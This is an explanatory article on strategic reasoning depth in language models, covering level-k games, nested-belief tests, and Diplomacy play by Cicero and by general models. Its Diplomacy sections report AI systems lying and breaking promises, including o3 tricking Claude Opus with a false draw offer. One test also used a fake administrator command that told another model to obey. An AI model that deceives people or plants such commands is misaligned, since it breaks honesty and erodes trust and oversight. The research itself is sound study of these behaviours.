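Early language models seemed to reason fewer steps ahead than people. *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* put them between levels 0 and 1. By 2025, models seemed to reason more steps ahead than people. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) asked five models to play the two-thirds game against students like Nagel's, 50 times each. The models' average guesses ranged from 22.24 for GPT-4o mini to 2.80 for Llama 4 Maverick. Among older Llama models, the average fell from 53 for the smallest to 18 for the largest.

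A low guess doesn't prove that a model reasoned its way there, because the game and its solution appear in countless textbooks. The same five models did badly at a two-player version that is much easier to solve. With two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 can never lose. Against first-year students, the models' average guesses were between 19 and 26. (Most people miss this too.)

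*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) suggests that small models recall a level of play associated with a type of game. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models play a game in which players contribute to a shared fund and each gains by contributing nothing. The models contributed less when the game had a fixed end than when it might continue indefinitely. But they did not cut their contributions in the last round, where backward induction would start.

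### Opponents at levels 0 to 9

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built games with unfamiliar numbers, in which a correct move identifies the depth behind it. Many games can't do this. Suppose two people each claim some of the items on a table and get nothing if their claims overlap. If level 0 claims the books, level 1 claims everything else, and level 2 claims the books again. An observer couldn't tell level 2 from level 0. In the four games of the study, levels 0 to 9 all make different moves:

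| Game | Rules | Moves from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Ask for 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for asking 1 less | 70, 68, 66 … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid, win or lose. The higher bidder gets 12, and a tie gives each player 6 | 0, 1, 2 … 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 and receive it if the two demands total 20 or less. If they total more, the lower demand earns 80 percent of its value and the other nothing | 20, 19, 18 … 11, 9 |
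| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a ring each name 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for naming exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, or 3 for naming 7 more than the right neighbour | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

In the first three games, a model could take a shortcut by noticing that the moves go down by, say, 2 at each step and multiplying. This shortcut fails in the ring game because the sequence jumps back up. If both neighbours name 11, naming 8 earns 8 + 10 = 18, but naming 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21. A model that kept subtracting 3 would be wrong from the fourth step on.

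Four models played against opponents at each level from 0 to 9, with 20 attempts per level, game and condition. In one condition the prompt described the opponent. For levels 0 to 3 it used sentences such as one about "a basic strategic thinker" who assumes that you are naive. For levels 4 to 9 it named the level and explained what levels mean. In the other condition, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level from them. Zhang and Sarkar added randomness to these moves, in three different amounts. The correct answer was always the move one level above the opponent's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the opponent described and then with past moves at the lowest randomness:

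| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When given a description of the opponent, three of the models were usually right, even in the ring game. They could therefore follow a chain of best responses well beyond the about four steps that people reach in experiments. Gemma began to fail only when it needed nine or ten steps. Sonnet played one level too low once the required depth passed four, but in every game at least 91 percent of its answers were within one level of the right one.

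The models' written reasoning helps explain Sonnet's mistakes. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted the move that each player said it expected from its opponent, without seeing the player's actual move. (Some researchers look for such beliefs in a model's internal activity instead, as in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026).) The stated expectations and the moves matched at almost every depth. Each best response in Sonnet's chains was also correct, but the chains had the wrong number of steps. Sonnet's mistakes began at about the point where the prompt switched from describing opponents to numbering them, so the wording may have caused them rather than the depth.

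When models had to infer their opponent's level, the results varied much more between games. At the lowest randomness, with all four games pooled, the depth of their moves still followed the required depth from 2 to 9. But against level-0 opponents, who moved at random in this condition, the models reasoned several steps too far. At depth 10 in the modified 11–20 game, they identified the opponent's usual move but asked for 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 attempts. With more randomness, accuracy fell and the models' stated expectations no longer matched their moves.

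However, the scoring in this condition penalises some good play. It accepts only the best response to the opponent's most likely move, even though the opponent's past moves vary. By the study's own formula, a level-9 opponent in the modified 11–20 game asks for 52 about 76 percent of the time and for more in nearly all other cases. The answer counted as correct, 50, earns an average of 50 + 0.76 × 24, or about 68, so the models that asked for 70 did better. In the Nash demand game, a level-3 opponent demands 17 only 44 percent of the time and usually demands less otherwise. The "correct" answer, 16, earns 5.7 on average, but 13 earns about 9.4. Against random bids in the all-pay auction, the best bid is 10, but the scoring counts 1 as correct. The very low scores in two of the games are therefore poor evidence that models can't work out an opponent's depth from its behaviour.

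Models also differed in how often their reasoning mentioned that the opponent might be thinking about them, from 6 percent of attempts for Sonnet to 66 percent for DeepSeek. All four were more accurate when it did. DeepSeek's accuracy was 21 percent with such a remark and 10 percent without. The remarks may not have caused the higher accuracy, since models may make them more often when the pattern is easy to see.

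### Recursion or extrapolation?

A player who improves with experience may be getting better at working out what others expect, or may just be continuing a trend. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tried to distinguish these explanations with a game in which 50 copies of a model each decide whether to join a project. Each copy has a private value between 0 and 49. Joining earns that value plus a bonus for each participant, minus a public price.

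Suppose the bonus is 0.25 per participant and the price is 27.49. In equilibrium, 30 players join. The participant with the lowest value, 20, earns 20 + 0.25 × 30 − 27.49 = 0.01. A player with a value of 19 would lose by joining. To work out whether joining pays, a player has to predict how many others will join, which depends on how many those others expect to join. Past prices don't affect the answer.

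The team used the same six prices in four orders. In two orders the price rose or fell steadily, and in the other two it jumped between high and low. Players saw the results of zero, three or six earlier rounds. A player who reasoned from the current price should do equally well in any order, while one who extrapolated from earlier rounds should do better when there was a trend.

With steadily rising prices and a bonus of 0.25, three rounds of history cut GPT-5's typical error from 6.2 participants to 0.8. When the price alternated up and down in shrinking swings, the error fell only from 15.9 to 7.3. A bonus of 0.75, which makes other players' decisions matter more, widened the difference. Three rounds cut the error from 11.1 to 5.6 with rising prices, but only from 18.7 to 14.2 with shrinking swings. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models behaved more like extrapolators than recursive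 reasoners. A second model, Qwen3-Plus, was less accurate but responded to the conditions in broadly the same way.

The team's other results weaken that conclusion. When the swings grew instead of shrinking, three rounds of history cut GPT-5's error from 17.2 to 3.3 with the smaller bonus, even though there was no steady trend to extrapolate. The order of prices also mattered a lot when players saw no earlier rounds, so something besides extrapolation must have varied between the conditions. And the equilibrium is the right target only if everybody else plays it. Without history, too many copies of GPT-5 joined at high prices and too few at low ones. A good strategist would use past rounds to learn about such errors.

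Models can learn an opponent's habits in simpler games. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, whose moves followed a pattern. The strongest models won more often than people did. The team also fitted programs to the players' choices, and the results suggested that these models tracked the opponent's behaviour in more detail than people did. A player can beat such a bot by recognising its pattern, without forming any beliefs about what it believes.

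### Stories about who knows what

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to reason about what others believe, know and want. They often test it with stories. For example, Amy and Ben watch somebody put a cake in the fridge. Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to the oven. Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is? The answer is the fridge, and finding it requires reasoning about a second-order belief, which is a belief about a belief. Longer chains of people give third-, fourth- and fifth-order questions. A team led by Winnie Street reported that language models had reached adult human performance on such questions.

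Many of the older questions were easier than they looked. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch the cake go into the fridge together, then "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has the same answer as "Where is the cake?" *Beyond Belief Nesting*, by You, Wang and colleagues (2026), counts how many different events a reader needs to settle each layer of such a question. In the story where Ben leaves, the reader needs two, one for what Amy believes and one for what she thinks Ben believes. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test, only 3 of 120 fourth-order questions needed four different events. In 85 percent of the 120, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

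The team wrote 1,000 new questions in which every layer depends on a different event. Without extended reasoning, GPT-6 Sol got 92 percent of first-order questions right but only 32.5 percent of fourth-order ones. The average for four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 73.5 to 20 percent. Extended reasoning raised the average to 60.5 percent at fourth order and 57.9 percent at fifth. Twenty people who answered questions on three of the stories got 6.7 percent right at fourth order, but unlike the models, they couldn't reread the text.

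Scores also depend a good deal on the format of the questions. With seven answers to choose from, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34 to 92.4 percent on one large set of questions, while GPT-6 Sol's barely improved.

Wrong answers often came from stopping too early. Of Gemma 4 31B's mistakes on fourth-order questions, 75 percent were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. The team also blocked the model's access to single paragraphs of the story. When the model had made this kind of mistake, the paragraph that mattered most was usually the one that determined the answer to the shorter question.

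To improve the results, the team had a model list who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, then used an ordinary program to trace the beliefs. Combined with extended reasoning, this raised the average to 83.2 percent at fourth order. Models managed nine or ten steps in Zhang and Sarkar's games but struggled with four in a story, perhaps because the games repeat one calculation, while each layer of belief in a story depends on a different fact about who saw what.

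### Why deeper is not always better

The best depth of reasoning is one step beyond your opponent's. Nagel's students averaged 36.73, so the winning number, two-thirds of that, was about 24.5. A level-2 player guesses 22.2, which is close. A level-3 player guesses almost 10 too low, and a perfectly rational player who assumes that everybody else is perfectly rational picks 0 and loses. Equilibrium play would be safe in a two-player zero-sum game, but it isn't here.

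Of the five models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o guessed best by this standard, both at about 22. Llama 4 Maverick was closest to equilibrium but furthest from winning. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of many kinds of games, found that models are generally more cooperative, fairer or closer to equilibrium than people.

Reasoning too many steps ahead also reduces a player's earnings in the 11–20 game. Against the people in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, asking for 17 earns an average of 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23. Going one step further, to 16, earns 22.4. A further step, to 15, earns only 16.2, less than the 20 a player can get without considering the opponent.

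Models can adjust their guesses when told who their opponents are. In another of Alekseenko and colleagues' tests, the opponents were first-year economics students. The students' real average guess was 29.31, which made 19.5 the winning number, and all five models' average guesses were within seven points of that. When the prompt described opponents who had done well on a test of careful thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.4 on average, and 24.9 against those who had done badly.

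Judging an opponent's level is harder outside such experiments, because nobody announces their level and people change it to suit their opponent. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had people play a game of this kind for money against other people and against language models. The participants chose significantly lower numbers against the models, mostly because more of them picked 0. A model that had learned from Nagel's results to guess 24 could then lose by reasoning too few steps.

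## How far ahead do AI systems plan in Diplomacy?

In the two-thirds and 11–20 games, players guess what the others will choose, and each player chooses only once. Diplomacy, a board game from the 1950s, also requires them to plan ahead and keep to their plans. Players have to predict what six rivals will do and persuade some of them to help, and the results of each turn affect many later ones. The best-known AI system to play it against people is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 by combining a language model with a planning program. Researchers have since tried general language models without a planner.

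### The rules

Each player controls one of seven European powers in the years before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. A game can also end in an agreed draw or at a turn limit. A power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it owns, so taking a centre from a neighbour strengthens one side and weakens the other.

Before each turn, the players negotiate in private. Their agreements are not binding, so long-term trust can be critical to success, as Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. Then each player secretly writes an order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its place, move to an adjacent province or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across the sea.

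The online publication Every ran its own games between AI models in 2025 and explains how fights work in *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*. Each unit has a strength of 1, each supporting unit adds 1, and the stronger side wins, with no luck involved. One army therefore can't push out another without help, which can come from a different player.

Say Italy asks Austria to support an attack on a Turkish centre this autumn and promises to return the favour in spring. Austria first has to predict whether Italy will attack Turkey, because the Italian army could instead march into Austria while the Austrian army is helping. Even if Italy is honest this autumn, Austria should ask whether Italy will still need an ally in spring. That depends on what the board will look like by then and on how the two have treated each other.

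An AI system can't search every possible combination of moves in Diplomacy. The game starts with 22 units, and if each had only ten possible orders, the first turn would allow 10<sup>22</sup> combinations. Minimax also lacks the guarantee it has in chess, because Diplomacy has seven players.

### How Cicero predicted the other players

Cicero's designers had earlier tried training a program entirely by self-play, as AlphaZero learned chess, on a version of Diplomacy without messages. The program became superhuman in two-player games but did badly with several humans, because it had learned habits that human allies didn't expect. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues also explain why a program shouldn't just imitate people. An imitator may learn accidental links between what people say and what they do, and it can't detect when keeping a promise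 would be foolish.

Cicero did both. The team had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, including 40,408 with messages. They trained an imitation model on these records to read the board, the recent moves and the conversation, and to estimate how likely a human would be to choose each set of orders. A planning algorithm called piKL then adjusted the estimates, on the assumption that players want to do well but don't stray too far from normal human behaviour. Player i maximises

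U<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) = u<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) − λ D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>i</sub> ‖ τ<sub>i</sub>).

Here π<sub>i</sub> is the player's policy, a list of probabilities for the orders it might give, and π<sub>−i</sub> is everyone else's policies. The first term, u<sub>i</sub>, is the policy's expected value. The second is a penalty, in which D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the policy departs from the imitation model's prediction, τ<sub>i</sub>. The larger λ is, the more the player favours typical human behaviour over maximising expected value.

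The algorithm finds these policies in rounds. In round t, it gives each action a<sub>i</sub> a probability proportional to

τ<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) × exp(Q<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) / λ),

where Q<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) is the action's expected value against the policies predicted so far. It then averages the result with those of all earlier rounds, so the new round counts for 1/t of the total.

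Suppose Cicero is playing France and has agreed with England that both will pull back. Given their friendly conversation, the imitation model assigns a probability of 0.8 to England pulling back and 0.2 to England attacking. It assigns a probability of 0.75 to a human in France's place pulling back. On a scale where 1 is outright victory, pulling back is worth 0.20 to England whatever France does. Attacking is worth 0.30 if France has pulled back and 0.10 if it hasn't, for an average of 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25.

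With λ = 0.05, pulling back gets a weight of 0.8 × e<sup>4</sup> = 43.7 and attacking gets 0.2 × e<sup>5</sup> = 29.7. The predicted chance of an English attack therefore rises from 20 to 40 percent. With λ = 0.5 it would rise only to 22 percent, and with λ = 0.01 to 97 percent.

France adjusts too. In this example, staying put is worth 0.20 to France, while pulling back is worth 0.30 if England keeps its word and 0.05 if it attacks. In the first round England looks trustworthy, so the probability that France pulls back rises from 75 to 89 percent. In the next round an English attack is more likely, so pulling back becomes less attractive. After many rounds, the predictions settle at about a 40 percent chance that England attacks and a 75 percent chance that France pulls back.

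Cicero then picked its own orders by a slightly different rule, choosing the action with the highest value of u<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) + λ log τ<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>), with λ at only 0.003. In the example, France's two options are now worth almost exactly the same, about 0.20, so the agreement decides the choice and Cicero pulls back. But the bonus for doing what a human would do after that conversation is only 0.003 × ln(0.75/0.25), or about 0.003. If staying put were worth 0.21, Cicero would stay and break its word.

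The real program also had to account for five other players and for conversations it couldn't see. For each rival, it ran the calculation using only the messages it had exchanged with that rival, so it didn't assume that the victim of a secret attack knew about the plan. It then adjusted its predictions for the chance that other players were coordinating with each other.

Bakhtin and colleagues use one position to show how conversation affects Cicero's predictions and moves. Cicero, playing France, has asked England to call off a fight. When England agrees to leave if France backs off, Cicero predicts that England will retreat 85 percent of the time, and moves its own fleet away as agreed. When England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack about 90 percent of the time and attacks first. In a third version, England demands that France also give up two positions on the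 coast. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would make it too vulnerable. In each case, Cicero estimates how people usually act after such a message and whether the sender would gain by doing something else, without using a separate lie detector.

### From a plan to a message

Cicero's language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the team relied on the planner for strategy. The planner gave the language model an intent, a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it was talking to. If the intent was for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with Italy's support, the language model might write a polite request for that support.

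Cicero's own part of the intent was the orders it currently meant to give. To choose the other player's part, it considered only actions that player was likely to take, either because they were in the player's interest or because of what the two had said to each other. It then picked the one that was best for Cicero. It was therefore looking for requests that the other player had some reason to grant.

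To teach the language model how messages relate to intents, the team had to label millions of old messages with the actions they were about. They trained another model on conversations that seemed truthful and had it predict what both players would do if the conversation ended in agreement right after a given message. They used these predictions as labels instead of the orders players later gave, because the players might have lied or changed their minds. On a small test set, 97 percent of the labels matched the message, compared with 77 percent for a simpler method.

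Experts judged messages that the language model wrote for 126 situations. The messages fitted Cicero's plan 76 percent of the time when the model was given neither the board position nor an intent, and 93 percent when it was given both. The share of messages they rated as notably good also rose, from 21 to 37 percent.

Several filters checked each message before Cicero sent it. Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense and caught 83 percent of it in a test. Another filter removed messages that made the intended actions less likely, though it caught only 65 percent of the messages that experts had marked as contradicting the plan. The last important filter recalculated how everybody would act after hearing each candidate message, and dropped those that would make Cicero's own planned orders less valuable. In 62 percent of 127 test situations, experts preferred the messages that passed this filter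 to those that failed.

This last filter is a small search over possible messages. Cicero simulated sending a message, predicted the orders players would give in response, and evaluated the result.

### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against opponents who did not know they were playing a program. It sent 5,277 messages and averaged a score of 25.8 percent, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 percent. Seven equally good players would each average about 14 percent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

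One player remarked after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but nobody in the league identified Cicero as one. The five-minute limit on each turn's negotiations probably helped, because it led people to write short messages and make mistakes too. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that longer negotiations, with more detailed plans, would be a harder test.

### How far did Cicero look ahead?

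Cicero's explicit search covered one turn. Its search algorithm, piKL, treated each turn as a separate game in which everybody acts once, and used a value function to estimate what would follow. The team trained the value function by self-play while keeping the players close to human behaviour. The value function could therefore reflect threats many turns away, just as AlphaZero's evaluation can favour a position long before checkmate.

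Diplodocus, a related program that Meta built for the version of the game without messages, shows how much foresight a value function can supply. Playing Germany, traditionally an army power, it opened by building a navy. The expert player Zijlstra, also a Cicero author, comments on the opening in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) and still doesn't play it in full, because it means relying on one ally to a degree that feels "uncomfortably committal". A program can evidently commit to a partnership early without searching through the years that follow, if it has learned from self-play that such positions turn out well.

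But Cicero's value function ignored conversation. Suppose two games reach the same position, but in one France has just lied to Italy about its orders. The function would give France the same value in both games, although Italy will be much less willing to help after the lie. Bakhtin and colleagues state that Cicero considered messages only in terms of the current turn's orders and did not model how they might affect its relationships later. On the next turn, the imitation model would predict less cooperation based on Italy's angry reply, so Cicero could respond to lost trust but could not weigh that loss before lying.

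Cicero's intents included actions for later turns, and it could discuss long-term plans. In one test game, it played Austria and encouraged Italy to attack Turkey over the following year. But the later actions came from a model that imitated people, and the planner had not checked them. Cicero also recalculated its intent whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn. It kept no separate record of a strategy, so any consistency from year to year came from the position on the board and the conversation so far.

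Cicero went somewhat further in recursive reasoning about how players respond to one another. It adjusted each player's predicted policy in response to the others' until they were roughly consistent, and it kept track of which conversations each rival had seen. Its victories show that good predictions for one turn, backed by a well-trained value function, are enough to beat most people at fast Diplomacy, but not that it could plan a relationship with another player.

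### Was it persuasive, and did it lie?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much of Cicero's success came from talking. People played two dozen games with Cicero, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. The team translated messages into a structured form that separates proposed moves from general chat, so that they could compare what players said with what they did. Cicero usually outplayed the humans, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than they were. The team concluded that it won mainly by strategy.

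When people play each other, talking is correlated with success, though only moderately. Li and colleagues had a language model label eight tactics in messages from human games, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight were more common in years when a player gained centres. The strongest correlation, 0.24, was for discussing specific moves, followed by 0.20 for rapport. Programs that used the labels to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61 percent of the time, against a baseline of 50 percent. Some of the correlation may arise because players in strong positions have more allies to write to and more moves to discuss. But winners also used more of these tactics than losers who had the same number of centres.

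Peter Park and colleagues cite Cicero's games as examples of deception in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England, then told England that it would help defend the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cross (2026) repeats the argument in *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%* and contrasts such behaviour with the design goal that Cicero should "never intentionally backstab" its allies. According to Cross, Cicero learned to make promises it never intended to keep.

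Wongkamjan's results are compatible with these examples, because a player who lies less often than people do may still lie sometimes. Cicero's intentions are harder to establish. Many of its broken promises can be explained without a plan to deceive. It could describe the orders it meant to give, then receive a message from another player, recalculate, and give different orders. A promise about next year could come from the imitation model without the planner having considered it, in which case Cicero intended neither to keep it nor to break it.

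The North Sea case looks more deliberate, and Cicero's design suggests how it could have happened. The language model had learned from human messages, including dishonest ones. The filter for damaging messages would tend to remove anything that revealed the coming attack, but it could let through a reassuring message that made the attack more likely to succeed. Cicero could therefore choose messages for their effect on a victim during the current turn, but it could not plan to be honest for three years so that a lie in the fourth would work, because nothing in the program represented the value of a good reputation.

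### Language models without a planner

General language models have to read the board, negotiate, remember who promised what, and write the orders themselves, whereas Cicero divided these tasks among separate parts.

Early results in 2025 were mixed. *SPIN-Bench*, a set of tests that includes puzzles, board games and Diplomacy, found that models planned a few steps ahead reasonably well but struggled with long chains of reasoning and with coordinating under uncertainty. Negotiation also seemed to make OpenAI's reasoning model o1 plan less coherently.

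Every was more impressed by the 18 models in its games and reported that the best ones had learned to lie and betray. In its most striking example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as its ally. OpenAI's o3 persuaded Opus to change sides by promising a four-way draw, which the rules of these games didn't allow. o3 then eliminated Opus and won. We can't tell from this one example whether o3 planned several turns ahead to use Opus against Gemini and then eliminate Opus, or made two separate decisions that each made sense at the time.

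Alex Duffy, who created Every's games, then led a more systematic study, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026). The study compared 13 language models and introduced a harness that lets even fairly small ones finish a game without special training. The harness turns the board into text, listing each unit's legal moves, the nearest enemies and the nearest centres it could take. It also gives the model recent orders, a five-point rating of its relationship with every other power, and a private diary for tracking its strategy.

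In a 2025 preprint by Duffy and colleagues, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of orders, and the games stopped in the game year 1925. The score is years survived plus centres held, plus a bonus for winning early. If the years are counted from 1900, which fits the published results, a model that survives to the end with ten centres scores 35. In the preprint's appendix, o3 comes first with 41.2, Kimi K2 second with 40.6, and the small model Gemma 3 12B last with 29.4.

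We can't tell from these scores how far ahead the models looked, partly because the opponents were so passive. Small models often ordered their units to hold when they could have attacked. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to discourage this. The final version told the model that holding never wins and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". With these instructions, the share of hold orders from another small model, Mistral-Small, fell from 59 to 24 percent, and Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. Telling a model to attack more often therefore greatly improved its results against these opponents, without any improvement in lookahead.

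The models also made many basic errors, and the game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of their orders as invalid. When the team removed the record of earlier orders from the prompt, Devstral-Small's orders succeeded more often, because earlier orders tended to influence the models' later ones. The record seems to have encouraged repetition, whereas a player following a plan should benefit from knowing its previous moves.

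Duffy and colleagues also asked whether good relationships could make a model play worse. Rivals stayed unusually friendly towards o3 even as it grew, so perhaps o3 was reluctant to attack its friends. It beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages, but by only 0.65 in games with them. The smaller lead with messages fits this idea, but that estimate is very uncertain. The difference between the two leads could easily be chance, since a rough calculation from the reported significance levels puts it below its standard error.

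### Replaying a critical moment

Full games are expensive and vary a lot, so the team also replayed single turns 30 to 120 times while changing one thing. Replaying turns needs about one-eightieth as much text from the models as playing full games. The method would also be a good way to test whether a change several turns away affects what a model does now.

The team used it to study persuasion instead. They set up a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships. It had one round of talks and had to use a particular approach, such as reasoning, a sincere apology or a lie. Mistral-Small played the other powers. An attempt succeeded if another power rated Turkey above "enemy" afterwards.

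Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness achieved little. Lies worked 11 percent of the time. A fake administrator's command, which told the other model to obey Turkey, worked 31 percent of the time. The command exploits a weakness of language models that human players don't share, so its success is weak evidence of skill at diplomacy. Each trial stopped after the talks, so the experiment couldn't show whether Turkey gained anything from being liked a little more or lost an ally two turns later because it had lied.

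### Do broken promises show long-term planning?

For four of the models, Duffy and colleagues checked promises against the orders that followed, using eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o found promises in France's messages, and a second copy judged whether France had kept them. France broke 35 percent of its promises on average when Gemini 2.5 Flash was playing, and 51 percent when Kimi K2 was. The table shows the percentage of promises broken, by type, rounded to whole numbers:

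| Model | Not to attack | To stay out of the way | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34 | 25 | 62 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 10 | 60 | 66 |
| Kimi K2 | 49 | 30 | 62 | 72 |
| Mistral-Small | 29 | 23 | 78 | 76 |

The models broke promises to do something much more often than promises to leave somebody alone. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models are starting to weigh how much a promise restricts them, and keep the ones that restrict them least. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that a model can break a promise to act by mistake, while leaving somebody alone requires no order. The study counted any failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that promised support and then wrote a faulty order, or forgot to write one, would be counted as breaking its promise. According to the preprint's appendix, support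 orders were rare and frequently invalid.

How often models break promises also depends on what they promise. Nearly half of Kimi K2's promises were about joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's, and every model often broke promises of this kind. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi but still broken each type at its own rate, it would have broken about 40 percent overall, so the mix accounts for roughly a third of the gap between them. The judgements are also somewhat noisy, as three versions of the GPT-4o judge agreed only moderately on 50 messages.

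The published data don't support Duffy and colleagues' conclusion, based on these results and their observations of play, that the models showed "sophisticated betrayal timing and long-term planning capabilities". The judge compared each promise only with the very next set of orders, so it couldn't detect a model that kept its promises for several years and then attacked when an ally was exposed. The team also didn't measure whether betrayals came at advantageous moments. They found that models betrayed immediate neighbours more often than distant powers, but models also have the most opportunities to attack or let down their neighbours.

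The models' diaries may already contain better evidence. Suppose a model wrote in 1904 that it would help Germany until Russia was beaten and then turn west. Researchers could check whether it did so, whether it first passed up smaller gains that would have alarmed Germany, and whether it dropped the plan if Russia unexpectedly recovered. They could also replay the turn without the diary entry. If the orders stayed the same, the model may have written down a plan without using it, as the four-in-a-row models did with their long variations.

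Such a test would still not show how well a model can maintain a lie under pressure, because a Diplomacy player can stop answering an ally's questions. The hidden-role game in Patel's *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026) is a harder test of that ability.

### Fast starts and stalled games

All the models that Duffy and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a ranking of 15 models based on public results, includes some slightly newer ones. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first with 60 percent, while o3, released about seven months earlier, has 58 percent. These scores don't show how the models won, so a higher score could reflect foresight, better tactics or fewer invalid orders.

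*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 step by step with COS-PLAY, a trained agent that draws on a growing collection of reusable skills. In a game as Austria, GPT-5.4 rushed to five supply centres by the second step, then made no progress for 13 phases. COS-PLAY scouted for its first four turns before committing itself. GPT-5.4 finished 16 of 60 games with three centres or fewer. Its worst result was one centre, while COS-PLAY never fell below three.

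A player who values the next gain and doesn't consider how the neighbours will respond would probably seize centres quickly and then stall. But one game is weak evidence for that explanation, and an early leader in Diplomacy can also stall because the other players unite against it.

COS-PLAY's apparent patience may not come from planning ahead either. In 5 of 28 games, it kept repeating the same orders and finished with just three centres. In two of those games, playing Italy, it ordered its fleet in Naples to support its army in Rome in 14 or 15 of 20 steps. The agent chose from a numbered list of actions and picked the first one in 85 percent of all steps. The first action was usually a support order, which tends to protect what a player already has. COS-PLAY may therefore have looked cautious partly because of how the list was arranged. Shuffling the list would be a simple way to test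 this.

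## Can models keep up a joint deception through days of questioning?

In a social deduction game, a secret minority has to deceive the majority through repeated rounds of discussion and voting. Its members must keep their stories consistent with each other, whereas a liar in Diplomacy usually has no partner's story to match. Silence looks suspicious, and one member's careless remark can expose the others.

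In 2024, it was news that language models could play such games at all. In *AMONGAGENTS*, Chi, Mao and Tang (2024) turned the video game *Among Us*, in which impostors sabotage a spaceship and murder its crew, into a text game and reported that the best models understood the rules and made decisions that fitted the situation. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set a much higher standard with Clocktower Bench, a contest between models in the more complicated game Blood on the Clocktower. He concluded that AIs are "now good enough to run a conspiracy".

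### The rules of Blood on the Clocktower

Every player secretly receives a character with a special power and belongs to either the good team or the smaller evil team. The evil team consists of a Demon and one or more minions, who know each other from the start. The good players know only their own characters. Each day, the players talk in public or in private and vote on whom to execute. Each night, the Demon secretly kills somebody. The good team wins by executing the Demon, and the evil team wins if the Demon outlasts the good team. Dead players can keep talking and influencing the game, as Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains.

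Six characters matter for the two games below:

| Character | Team | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Good | Learns at the start that one of two players is a particular minion |
| Undertaker | Good | Learns each night which character the town executed that day |
| Saint | Good | Loses the game for the good team if the town executes them |
| Imp | Evil (Demon) | Kills a player each night |
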